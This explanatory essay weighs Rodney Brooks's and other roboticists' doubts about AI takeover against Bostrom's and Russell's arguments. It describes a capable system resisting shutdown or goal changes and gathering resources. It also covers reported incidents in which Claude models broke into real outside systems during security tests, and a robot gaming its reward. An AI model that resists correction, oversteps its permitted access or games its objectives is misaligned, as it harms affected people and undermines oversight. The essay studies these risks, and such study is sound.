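# Why some leading roboticists doubt an AI catastrophe, and how their public forecasts have fared

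## What is the dispute, and who is Rodney Brooks?

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of human extinction, or of people permanently losing control over their own future. The debate centres on AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others think a takeover is plausible enough that people should work on preventing it well before anyone can build such systems. Some senior roboticists think this fear is premature. The most prominent is Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of forecasts, with dates, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and he has publicly scored them every January since.

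### The technology under discussion

Most of the AI now in the news comes from deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple numerical units on large amounts of data. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products together with a threshold, and squeezes the total into a fixed range. The standard training method, backpropagation, works backwards from the error in the network's answer to find how much each weight contributed, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that engineers had this kind of unit by 1960. "Deep" referred to the number of layers, which was about twelve in 2012, compared with two or three in earlier networks.

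A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system trained on text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are familiar examples.

General AI, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, though writers draw the line in different places. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* reports a 2013 survey that asked much-cited AI researchers about machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does research on AI safety and takes Bostrom's side.) For *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Brooks rewrote the question before answering it, asking instead about machines "recognizably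 as intelligent and as conscious as humans". A machine could meet the survey's standard without meeting Brooks's, so some of the disagreement over dates comes from predicting different things.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

As of December 2026, AI agents built on LLMs often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Robots are far behind. The most advanced ones can do complex tasks like those in their training but will very probably fail at anything else, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report that appeared in October.

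### What Bostrom and Russell fear

The worry predates the technology. Scientific American's *Don't Panic about AI* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultra-intelligent machine could be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

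The argument in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* depends on that condition. In MIRI's summary, developers keep making AI better at planning and at building predictive models of the world because both abilities are worth money. Neither ability requires feelings. Developers also have good commercial reasons to use the system for AI research, which speeds up the improvement. The system becomes more autonomous and harder for people to inspect. Eventually, it may come to treat people as resources or competition just by carrying out the actions its planning ranks highest.

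Russell, in a reply to Brooks and others, gave the argument a more mathematical form. Designers give a system a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and the system picks the actions with the highest expected score. If the state of the world depends on n quantities and the score includes only k of them, an optimiser will often drive the rest to extreme values. Wherever giving up some of an unscored quantity yields a little more of a scored one, the trade raises the score, so the best-scoring plan repeats it until there is nothing left to give up. Suppose a system runs a factory and is scored on output and cost, but not on the condition of the river next door. If dumping waste in the river saves any money, the best-scoring plan is to dump all of it.

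An engineer who notices the river can add a term for it to the system's score. Russell argues that this fix might stop working because a sufficiently capable system, whatever its task, will tend to keep itself running and acquire computers and other physical resources, since both help with the task. On that reasoning, a person who tries to switch the system off or rewrite its score is an obstacle to the task.

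The claim is that a very capable system with a badly specified goal could displace human control without any hostility toward people. The system need not be conscious, since Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves that question open. The claim also doesn't depend on general AI being close. The median researcher in the 2013 survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, and Bostrom objected that the answers gave too little probability to later dates. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that human-level AI within a small number of decades seemed credible, with great uncertainty in both directions. His main concern was what he called scalable control, or how to build a system that keeps behaving as its makers intended however intelligent it becomes.

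The argument is conditional, though. Russell's short version describes what a sufficiently capable system would tend to do, but not when such a system might exist or how software would achieve its aims in a physical world that people currently run. A roboticist is likely to challenge the argument on those two points.

### Brooks's career and his case

Brooks earned degrees in pure mathematics at Flinders University in South Australia and became a graduate student in AI in January 1976. His master's thesis, which he now calls terrible, proved that a particular machine-learning algorithm converges. He moved to the United States in 1977, when by his count there were three mobile robots in the world. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), he said the one at Stanford took six hours to cross sixty feet of a large room. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 1981 and joined the MIT faculty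 in 1984, where he is now an emeritus professor. He directed MIT's AI Laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and then was founding director of its successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

He has also spent more than three decades selling robots. MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks* lists him as a founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, and its chief technology officer from 1990 to 2008. Brooks says the company put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but it was bankrupt by February 2026. In 2008 he founded Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots to factories. Both models had a humanlike upper body and no legs. One Sawyer in an Oregon factory had logged 35,236 hours when its owners retired it in late 2025. Rethink closed in October 2018, nine months after Brooks published his forecasts. He is now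 chief technology officer of Robust.AI, a company he co-founded that supplies mobile robots to warehouses and factories.

That history makes him unusually qualified to judge one question, how much work it takes to turn a demonstration into a product that customers keep using. It also gives him a commercial stake, because humanoid-robot start-ups want to sell to the same warehouses as Robust.AI. Brooks is among those start-ups' harshest critics. His group at MIT began building humanoids in 1992, and he says a slide from a talk he gave in 1998 is pretty much the pitch that humanoid start-up founders make today.

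His doubts about AI rest on three arguments:

- Intelligence in the world needs a body. A machine that cannot find its way around and handle things, Brooks told Ford, lacks something important to understanding the world.
- Technology spreads slowly. In an essay of August 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, allows software twenty years or more to reach wide use, and reckons that the technologies which reshaped the world economy each took over fifty years of large-scale deployment to do it. Deployment friction is a convenient name for the costs, habits, rules and physical equipment that cause the delay.
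- Observers overrate progress. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, described "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly.

When Brooks published his 2018 list of forecasts, he complained that pundits, including himself, bore no responsibility for being right or wrong. So he attached years to his opinions, mostly in the form "no earlier than" or "by", and promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will be 95.

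### Four claims that often travel together

People who doubt that AI will bring catastrophe may mean that general AI is far off, that capable robots are far off, that a takeover is unlikely, or that work on the risk now is wasted. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. Brooks has made all four claims at one time or another, some much more carefully than others.

Brooks thinks people can build general AI, but that it will take a very long time. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that machines as intelligent and conscious as humans were well over a hundred years away, perhaps many hundreds. When Ford asked for the year by which the odds of general AI would reach 50%, Brooks said 2200 and added that it was just a guess. The average across Ford's 18 respondents was 2099. In May 2019 Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he wished he had said 2300.

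Brooks has long expected robots to become common in homes, farms and hospitals, and he makes his living from them. His doubts about robots are limited to general-purpose ones with hands like ours. One of his five new forecasts from 2025 is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He dismissed Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants as "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). He may well be right about hands, but general AI is about mental work, and a system could do nearly all of that from a data centre. Slow progress in robotics is evidence that general AI is distant only if intelligence depends on a body, which is why the argument from embodiment matters so much.

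Brooks's statements about AI takeover are not quite consistent. In a 2014 essay carried by Robohub, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He went further in 2017, when he placed AI that might try to destroy us among the fears "of things that are not going to happen". Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make* (2017) quotes that passage from the MIT Technology Review version of his "deadly sins" essay. In 2019 he argued that if general AI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about what threats it might pose. That professed ignorance does not support the flat denial of 2017, because not knowing how dangerous something will be is no reason to put the danger near zero. He gave no probability with any of these statements. The fairest reading is probably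 that Brooks rules out a takeover for several generations and has no settled view about what comes after.

Brooks also claims that work on the risk now is wasted. He wrote in 2014 that worrying about intentionally evil AI was "an immense waste of time", and in 2017 that there was "no point in qualming". This doesn't follow just from general AI being far away. MIRI argues that it would be little comfort to learn that general AI is 200 years away if safe general AI turned out to be 250 years away, since in existing computer-controlled machinery safety tends to lag behind capability. Brooks also needs the premise that early work would not help, which he supports by saying that the world will have changed so much by then that nobody can picture the problem. He invites people to imagine reading Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and trying to work out from it how computers would change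 the world over the next 70 or 80 years. This seems a fair objection to detailed plans for the year 2200, but it loses most of its force if general AI arrives in the 2030s, so his case against working on the risk depends heavily on his dates.

Brooks does take the safety of systems already in use seriously. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he asks for boxes around AI products and control over where people apply them, and warns of economic and perhaps safety upheavals otherwise. In his January 2026 review, he predicts an arms race in mechanisms for keeping LLMs boxed in. He stressed to Ford the security risk of governments, criminals and lone hackers exploiting the digital systems on which everyone now depends. He opposes regulating the underlying technology or the research behind it, but told Ford that governments should regulate what a system may do, such as whether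 self-driving delivery trucks may double-park in the crowded parts of San Francisco.

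## Why did Brooks call malevolent AI a distant worry, and does the argument hold?

Brooks, then chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics, argued against fearing malevolent AI in an essay of 11 November 2014, which Robohub carried. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was new, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had been warning the public about AI. Brooks told everyone to relax because he thought the people raising the alarm had misread the recent progress.

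### The argument of November 2014

The essay is informal, but it contains an argument with a definite shape:

1. A successfully malevolent AI would need four things: an intent to do something, a direct understanding of the world, "dexterous hands and/or other tools" that could out-manipulate people, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them.
2. Present AI has none of these, and deep learning does not provide them.
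3. Faster computers will not provide them either, because people first have to work out how such abilities operate.
4. Understanding the world, out-manipulating people and outwitting them are each much harder than making an aircraft land on a branch, and that took over a century.
5. So malevolent AI is most likely centuries away, and worrying about it now is a mistake.

Brooks illustrated the gap between present AI and the four requirements with the Roomba, which he called perhaps the robot with the most volition in the world. It comes out on schedule, steers around furniture that may have moved since its last run, and detects stairs by triply redundant methods. When its acoustic sensors pick up rattling dirt, it circles the spot until the noise drops below a set threshold. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, whereas even a sheep recognises humans as a special category. It has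 no understanding that people have anything to do with the dirt, or that houses exist. Rethink's Baxter could detect that it had hit somebody and back off, but it could not connect the person in its path with the person who trained it.

Brooks used bird flight as evidence of how long progress can take. He wrote that winged aircraft had existed for well over 100 years, but researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT had only very recently got one to land on a branch, as birds do constantly. Faster computers helped, but the advance came from working out the mathematics of stalling wings.

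Brooks forecast that, with spectacular luck, AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years, or by 2044, and that robots using it probably wouldn't be aware of people in any serious way.

If a malevolent AI would need all four abilities, Brooks's conclusion holds as long as any one of them is centuries away. This makes the argument fairly robust, since he can be wrong about the other three, but his critics disputed both the list and the timeline.

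### Must a dangerous AI be malevolent?

Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in January 2015. He thought the essay dispelled myths about current AI excellently, and he called its point about computing power entirely correct, but he objected that Brooks had answered a worry that MIRI did not share. Brooks compared the fear to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that humans cannot be trusted and starts killing them. In Bostrom's scenario the AI does not resent humans, so intent to harm does not belong on the list.

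Bensinger's main illustration was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov lost because Deep Blue was good at finding moves that led to winning positions, whether or not it wanted to win. Bensinger asked readers to imagine a system with that kind of skill at arranging things in the world instead of pieces on a board. He also compared such a system to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, by being better at seizing limited resources.

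He could also point to a real accident. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost the company $440 million. This shows that software can do great damage without ill will, but not that it could do lasting damage when people are determined to stop it, since the trading code did nothing to keep itself running.

The argument for that further step is theoretical. It rests on Russell's point that a capable enough system will tend to gather resources and keep itself running whatever its task. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) applies this to a superhuman system whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. The system would calculate more digits if it had more computers and fewer if its goal were changed.

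Russell replied to Brooks in the same online discussion, which the website Edge had organised around a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Russell wrote that the primary concern was "the ability to make high-quality decisions", with quality measured by a score that the designers may have got wrong. Brooks's example fits this description rather well. A Roomba responds to the noise of dirt in its air flow without understanding why anyone wants a clean floor. It is safe because it can only vacuum, not because it lacks an understanding of people.

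This reply succeeds against the first item on Brooks's list, since an argument that malicious AI is far away doesn't show that indifferent AI is too. The other three items still apply, because Russell's argument is about a "sufficiently capable" system, and a system able to displace human control would need something close to what Brooks described: a working knowledge of the world, a way to act on it, and the ability to get past people who object.

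Some participants doubted that intelligence was the important part of the danger. Lanier (2014) argued in *The Myth Of AI* that a swarm of cheap killer drones would be just as deadly whether teenagers or an AI controlled it, so society should worry about the drones. MIRI answered that this was like crediting humans' rule over the planet to their limbs instead of their intelligence.

### How much can anyone know about the date?

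Bensinger's other main objection was that Brooks had confused how bad a risk is with how soon it will arrive. Bostrom directed an Oxford institute that studied technology on a timescale of centuries, and it would have been out of character for him to lose interest in a critical technology because it was 50 years off. He and his allies expected general AI later than the much-cited researchers in the 2013 survey did. They wanted to start work early because they thought making it safe would take several decades of careful preparation.

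The two sides were closer on dates than the tone of the essay suggests. In a forum thread titled *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter agreed with most of Brooks's essay and thought safety research was probably mostly premature. Another also expected general AI to be far off but did not endorse the call to relax, because safety work is more likely to succeed if it starts early. The word "centuries" matters because Brooks's call to relax depends on a very long delay.

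Brooks's evidence included a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which MIRI had published. They had collected 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', and forecasters strongly tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". In the next paragraph he gave his lizard forecast and told everybody to relax.

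In a comment that Bensinger quotes, Sotala found it "slightly curious" that Brooks said the date of human-level AI was unknown, then confidently put it too far off to be worth worrying about. Sotala thought the reasonable conclusion from the study was that human-level AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that nobody should be confident either way.

Past forecasts of human-level AI that proved wrong were all too early, which supports Brooks slightly by giving later dates more weight. But in 2014 only forecasts whose dates had passed could be marked right or wrong, and since human-level AI did not exist, every one of those had to be too early. The record would have looked the same whether the true date was 2030 or 2300. The study also found no advantage for experts, so it gives no reason to trust Brooks's own guess more than a non-expert's.

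Bensinger and Russell each responded to the remaining argument, the one from flight, with a historical example. Bensinger's was a scientifically literate person in 1850, who could reasonably doubt, after a long series of failed flying machines, that anyone would fly within 60 years. But that person would have had no good grounds for saying that flight was centuries away. Choosing between 50 years and 500 would require understanding flight well enough to know what was missing.

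Russell's example was nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from transmuting atoms as "moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell remarked that a breakthrough can follow an expert's denial within hours, whereas Brooks had suggested centuries. The example is a good warning against trusting authority, but Russell hand-picked it, and Szilard did not have his uranium experiment until 1939. One example of a fast breakthrough and one of a slow one don't establish how long general AI will take.

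The bird comparison has a further weakness. Aircraft designers built runways rather than trying to make planes land on branches. Long before any aircraft could perch, aircraft were carrying passengers across oceans and bombing cities, which no bird can do. Bensinger made a related point when he wrote that advanced AI need not become more human-like, any more than a jet is bird-like. If AI is like aircraft in this respect, the animal abilities that are hardest to match may not be the ones that determine how powerful or dangerous a machine is.

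### Brooks's later answers

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, widened his target to "runaway" AI, writing that fears of it conquering humans or making them irrelevant were "not even remotely well grounded". A runaway system need not be malevolent, so this denial does cover Bostrom's scenario. His reasons were about capability. A chess program can beat the world champion without being able to explain a move, and a program that correctly labels a picture of a baby cannot tell a robot where to reach to pick the baby up. Brooks (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence*, added that people who reason about a far-future AI are reasoning about magic, from which they can derive any consequence they like. That objection has some force against Russell, who doesn't explain how anyone would build his "sufficiently capable" system. Neither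 piece explains why a capable system with a badly chosen goal would be harmless.

A TechCrunch interviewer asked Brooks about the issue in 2017, and *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* reprints part of the exchange. Brooks said that Hawking, Musk and the astronomer Martin Rees do not work in AI, and that people who do know how hard it is to turn anything into a product. Russell does work in AI, so this does not answer his argument. The interviewer then pointed out that Musk was worried about what AI would become, not how smart it already was. Brooks turned to regulation and asked exactly what behaviour Musk wanted to change today. That is a fair question to ask someone who wants a law now, but it does not address the forecast about future systems.

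He came much closer to an answer that September, when his essay on the seven deadly sins (Brooks, 2017) treated "misaligned values" separately from AI that dislikes people, the distinction Bensinger had accused him of missing. He quoted an unnamed opponent, whose position matches Russell's, on a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips because paper clips are its only goal. Brooks replied that no such program could ever exist, because any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal humans had set would also understand that it was causing those humans problems.

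This is Brooks's best reply, and it has some merit. A machine that is brilliant at engineering but totally ignorant of what its makers meant does seem unlikely, especially now that LLMs learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But Russell's argument doesn't depend on the machine being ignorant. A system can represent perfectly well that people object to a plan and still choose it if their objections don't affect how it scores plans. Brooks would have to show that a system that understood what people want would also tend to act on it, and he asserts this without arguing for it. He also conceded that milder versions of the problem already existed, such as websites that keep advertising flights to a city the reader has just bought a ticket to. He blamed badly designed evaluation functions, and Russell would say much the same.

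In the same essay, Brooks also called mathematical proof of an AI's safety "a vain hope", because large teams working for years cannot prove that a 1,000-line program is secure against hackers. He may be right, but the difficulty of proving safety is hardly a reason to worry less. He added that people lived with horses and used them for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. Horses are autonomous, have desires and are much stronger than we are. But they don't plan better than we do, and people bred them to be tractable, so a closer parallel to Bostrom's scenario would put humans in the horse's position.

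The following spring, Brooks (2018) turned to the people warning about AI danger. *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* reviewed the output of a research institute in the East San Francisco Bay that works on the mathematics of safe general AI, a description that fits MIRI. He counted 93 papers, talks, chapters and reports since 2001, about what he would expect from one middling professor with students. By his count, 36 of them, including all ten archival journal papers, only predicted when general AI would arrive, and nobody had used any of the rest in an application. If the count is right, it is a serious criticism of the institute's productivity and supports his claim that early safety work achieves little, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

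Brooks has become slightly more careful about dates. In an interview excerpted in *best thing i read this week* (2025), he compares today's AI researchers to Newton attempting alchemy with no knowledge of the atomic nucleus. He says general AI "could be 300 years away" because researchers are working with the wrong kind of material. Sotala could accept that wording, but it no longer supports Brooks's advice to relax, since general AI could also be much nearer.

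### The four conditions in 2026

Twelve years later, events have tested parts of Brooks's list.

Intent is the hardest item to score because Brooks never explained how anyone would recognise a lizard's intentionality. In an undated video quoted by The Robot Report, he described AI systems as narrow tools without even an insect's intentionality, which he defined as wants and desires. If he means felt wants, no test is available, but if he means pursuing a goal through many steps and setbacks, AI agents now do that in long software jobs.

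The more useful evidence concerns whether harm requires malice. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

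The incidents support Bensinger and Russell on the point where they disagreed most sharply with Brooks in 2014, because the models did harm while carrying out an assigned task and showed no sign of hostility. They also weaken Brooks's 2017 reply, because the models continued despite having information suggesting that they were affecting real people's systems. But the incidents illustrate Russell's theory imperfectly. People had given the models a false description of the situation, so part of the fault lay in the briefing. The assessment also does not describe a system protecting itself from shutdown or gathering resources for later use, which is the part of the theory that explains how accidents could lead to a takeover.

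Brooks can still argue that AI doesn't understand the world. He told an interviewer for Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* that LLMs "don't know what's true"; they know which words go together, and will need grounding in reality. This is hard to reconcile with their recent results in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, however well the words fit. It better describes their grasp of physical things. His timescale has held up less well. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and took this as a sign that AI capable of improving AI was a long way off. Programs reached that student's level within nine years.

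The requirement for hands remains unmet, but Brooks wrote "and/or other tools", and the 2026 incidents involved no hands. Network access was enough for the models to affect other people's systems. It would not be enough for them to run a power station or a mine without human help, and a lasting takeover might well require them to do so.

In 2016, Brooks proposed an informal test of whether a machine understands people. A human translator who had read a story about a child's death in a terrorist attack could say which characters were sad and which would mourn for months, while a translation program probably could not. Current LLMs answer such questions easily. But this is weak evidence that they could outwit wary people for long enough to take control from them permanently, which is far harder.

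The closest thing to an outside judgement on all these abilities together comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

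METR's main finding partly supports Brooks. He said in 2014 that AI was not dangerous because it lacked the necessary abilities, and METR, which had no stake in his argument, gave much the same reason for judging the risk low in 2026. But he expected AI to lack those abilities for centuries, and METR's judgement covers only one company's models at one date. If the risk is low because AI's abilities are limited, it could rise as they improve, and AI companies are spending heavily to improve them.

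## Do other leading roboticists agree?

Many do, though not all. Alan Winfield, Daniela Rus, Ken Goldberg, Noel Sharkey and Marc Raibert have publicly dismissed the idea that machines will take over, though some of their reasons are much better than others. But in 2023, several other roboticists signed a warning about human extinction from AI.

Doubts about humanoid robots don't count here as opinions about an AI takeover. For example, in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) in November, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said humanoids are rarely the correct solution for an application.

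### Machines that do as they are told

Rus headed CSAIL, the MIT laboratory Brooks once directed, when she gave a speech on public fears of AI in 2017. In *Remarks about AI*, she called AI "just a tool", neither good nor bad in itself, whose effects depend on what people choose to do with it. Raibert, who founded the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told TIME that robots are "as dumb as toasters" and do what people tell them to do, usually only in a well-defined environment. Brooks has similarly said that AI systems have no wants or desires.

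Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thinks the problem is that AI does literally what people say. In a radio interview, Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023), he gave the example of someone who wants to teach a robot to jump and rewards it for every inch it gets off the ground. The robot may fetch a ladder and climb it, earning the reward without jumping and perhaps scratching something on the way. Niekum asked listeners to imagine a self-driving car or an AI weapon that takes instructions just as literally.

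The reward depends only on height, just as the score in Russell's factory example left out the river. A robot that is "just a tool" can still cause this kind of accident, but it is far from taking over if its owner can still take the ladder away.

### General AI as a distant prospect

Rus also argued that nobody had any real idea how to get from narrow AI to general AI, and that experts generally thought people were decades away from needing to worry. For example, she said that AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not handle a larger board or play chess, poker or even Go Fish. She also said that AI could not put together unfamiliar combinations of ideas, and that computers could not write a compelling legal brief. She expected such limits to stop AI from outthinking humanity.

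Nine years later, most of the limits Rus listed for mental work are gone. A single LLM can draft a brief and play a hand of poker, and AI's results in mathematics have made her remark about unfamiliar ideas out of date. Her doubts about robots in construction and forestry have held up better.

She ended more carefully, arguing that people should agree on concrete benchmarks for when to worry, because the worst case could not happen overnight and anyone who knew the warning signs could "hit the brakes". This is probably the closest any of the doubters came to treating the risk as real but manageable. However, she named no benchmarks, and the plan works only if the signs come early and the people in charge then agree to stop, which isn't guaranteed. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still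 appealing to rival laboratories and governments to cooperate in order to "pace" the most advanced AI.

Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, has studied robot grasping for more than 30 years. In a magazine interview for the Rotman School of Management (2020), he said the idea of superintelligence coming to dominate humans "is science fiction", because general AI was very far away. He was convinced that people would stay far ahead of machines in general intelligence and dexterity for at least 20 years, and maybe 50 to 100.

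In that interview, Goldberg told readers not to expect a dexterous robot within five or ten years, and so far he has been right. He also did not expect a self-driving taxi "in our lifetime", but Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that October. He had seen no evidence that AI could do anything truly creative, but by 2024 he had changed his mind. He told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that LLMs were "astoundingly good" at things that surprised him, including creativity. According to the host, who chose not to debate it with him, he still put little weight on an intelligence explosion.

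Earlier, in *Countering singularity sensationalism*, Goldberg (2015) had compared fear of the singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human abilities, to the racist panic over Chinese immigrants in nineteenth-century America. The comparison might explain how a fear spreads, but it gives no reason to think this one is mistaken.

### Present harms

In a 2014 Guardian essay, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*, Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, wrote that people who expect ever-cleverer machines to overwhelm humanity are simply wrong. In a second Guardian essay that year, *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, he argued that they privilege a hypothesis, which means giving one possibility serious attention without evidence that singles it out from the many others. He asked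 readers to imagine that someone invents faster-than-light travel within 100 years, and then to hear one nightmare after another about its misuse. He argued that they would soon want to stop all research on it and forget about climate change, although nobody had given them any reason to expect the invention.

The warning about attention is sound, and it was stronger in 2014, when nobody could point to a system much like the one they feared. But the comparison with faster-than-light travel is unfair, because such travel conflicts with known physics, while the human brain proves that general intelligence is physically possible.

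Winfield was no less skeptical by 2017. Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017) carries his opening statement from a British Academy debate, in which he called out-of-control superintelligence "a fantasy". He worried instead about the "rather unintelligent AIs" that were deciding loan applications and piloting driverless cars. He said robotics needed the dull safety engineering that goes into washing machines and aircraft. He proposed an accident-investigation branch for driverless cars, like the one for aviation, and was leading work on a standard that would let people find out why a robot had made a particular decision.

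These are good proposals for the systems he had in mind, and some would probably help with more capable ones. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and the industry could then change its aircraft. If people permanently lost control to AI, they couldn't correct the failure this way, so the method doesn't cover the case that worries Bostrom.

Sharkey, an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, rejected the 2023 extinction warning outright. He said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He pointed to systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that researchers had found to be inaccurate and prejudiced, and said that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from these problems.

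Niekum, who had signed the warning, raised some of the same problems in his radio interview, including false arrests caused by facial recognition. Present harms are therefore no reason to deny future ones. Sharkey's argument also depends on the claim that work on one takes effort away from the other. That is plausible for a government with few AI specialists, but he offered no evidence for it.

Gill Pratt is often quoted on this side, though his remarks are less about takeover than they seem. He managed the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military research competition in which 24 teams sent robots into a simulated disaster zone. In Defense One's *Here’s What The Military’s Top Roboticist Is Afraid Of* (2015), he said he didn't worry about a robot on the loose doing physical damage: "The danger is not in the legs. It's in the camera and the microphone." He opposed an immediate ban on autonomous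 weapons, which he thought rested on emotional fear of something far in the future.

Pratt argued that robot bodies are not the danger, but that does not address fears about software. He was very worried about the security of phones and other networked devices. He warned that robots that share skills through the cloud would also share malware, so one infection could affect them all. Unlike Brooks, he also expected abrupt change. He thought robotics would reach a tipping point, at a date nobody could predict, after which change would be fast "because it will build on itself".

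### Roboticists who expect machines to win, or fear it

Hans Moravec is best known for observing that much of what people find easy, such as clearing up after a dinner party, is very hard for robots. Goldberg told 80,000 Hours that this had stayed true for 35 years. Yet Moravec himself predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that machines would overtake people and succeed them. He welcomed the prospect and regarded the machines as humanity's descendants, though many people would consider it a catastrophe.

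The 2023 warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*, came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some distinguished roboticists signed it. Among them are Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, who wrote the textbook *Behavior-Based Robotics*, about an approach that Brooks did much to found, and Jean-Claude Latombe of Stanford, who wrote a standard work on how robots plan their movements. Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton and Florian Shkurti of Toronto, who work on how robots learn or how they can operate safely around people, also signed.

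Signing the sentence doesn't commit anyone to much, because it contains no probability, date or mechanism. Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at the University of Bath, complained to the Science Media Centre that it did not indicate how AI could kill eight billion people. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a robotics lecturer at the University of Surrey, thought the warning was mostly about people misusing AI, and noted that other experts considered a takeover unlikely with current technology. Of the roboticists who signed, Niekum at least gave a reason, which was similar to Russell's.

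It is hard to say which view is more common among roboticists, because neither group is a representative sample. The signatories chose to sign, and journalists and event organisers chose most of the doubters.

### Who gains from reassurance, and who from alarm?

Raibert made his most direct statement about robot takeover at a technology conference in Riyadh on 9 February 2025. He acknowledged some fear that robots would "take over the world and eliminate people", but said he didn't think it was a serious concern. Arab News' *Boston Dynamics founder not concerned about robot takeover, warns against overregulation* (2025) reports no argument for this view, but does report his worry that too much regulation would deny people the benefits of AI and robotics. His company sells robots, which gives him an obvious reason to hold both opinions.

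Goldberg was chief executive of a robotics company when he called superintelligent domination science fiction, and Brooks sells robots to warehouses. Their interests are mixed, however. Calling robots "dumb as toasters" doesn't help sell them, and Goldberg called robots "incredibly klutzy" while running a business that made them. Such admissions deserve more trust than reassurances because they could drive away customers. But Goldberg also has something to lose from hype. He told 80,000 Hours that he feared a robotics bubble would burst and research money would dry up.

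Commercial interest can't explain all the scepticism. Sharkey declared "No vested interests", and he was more categorical than anyone who sells robots.

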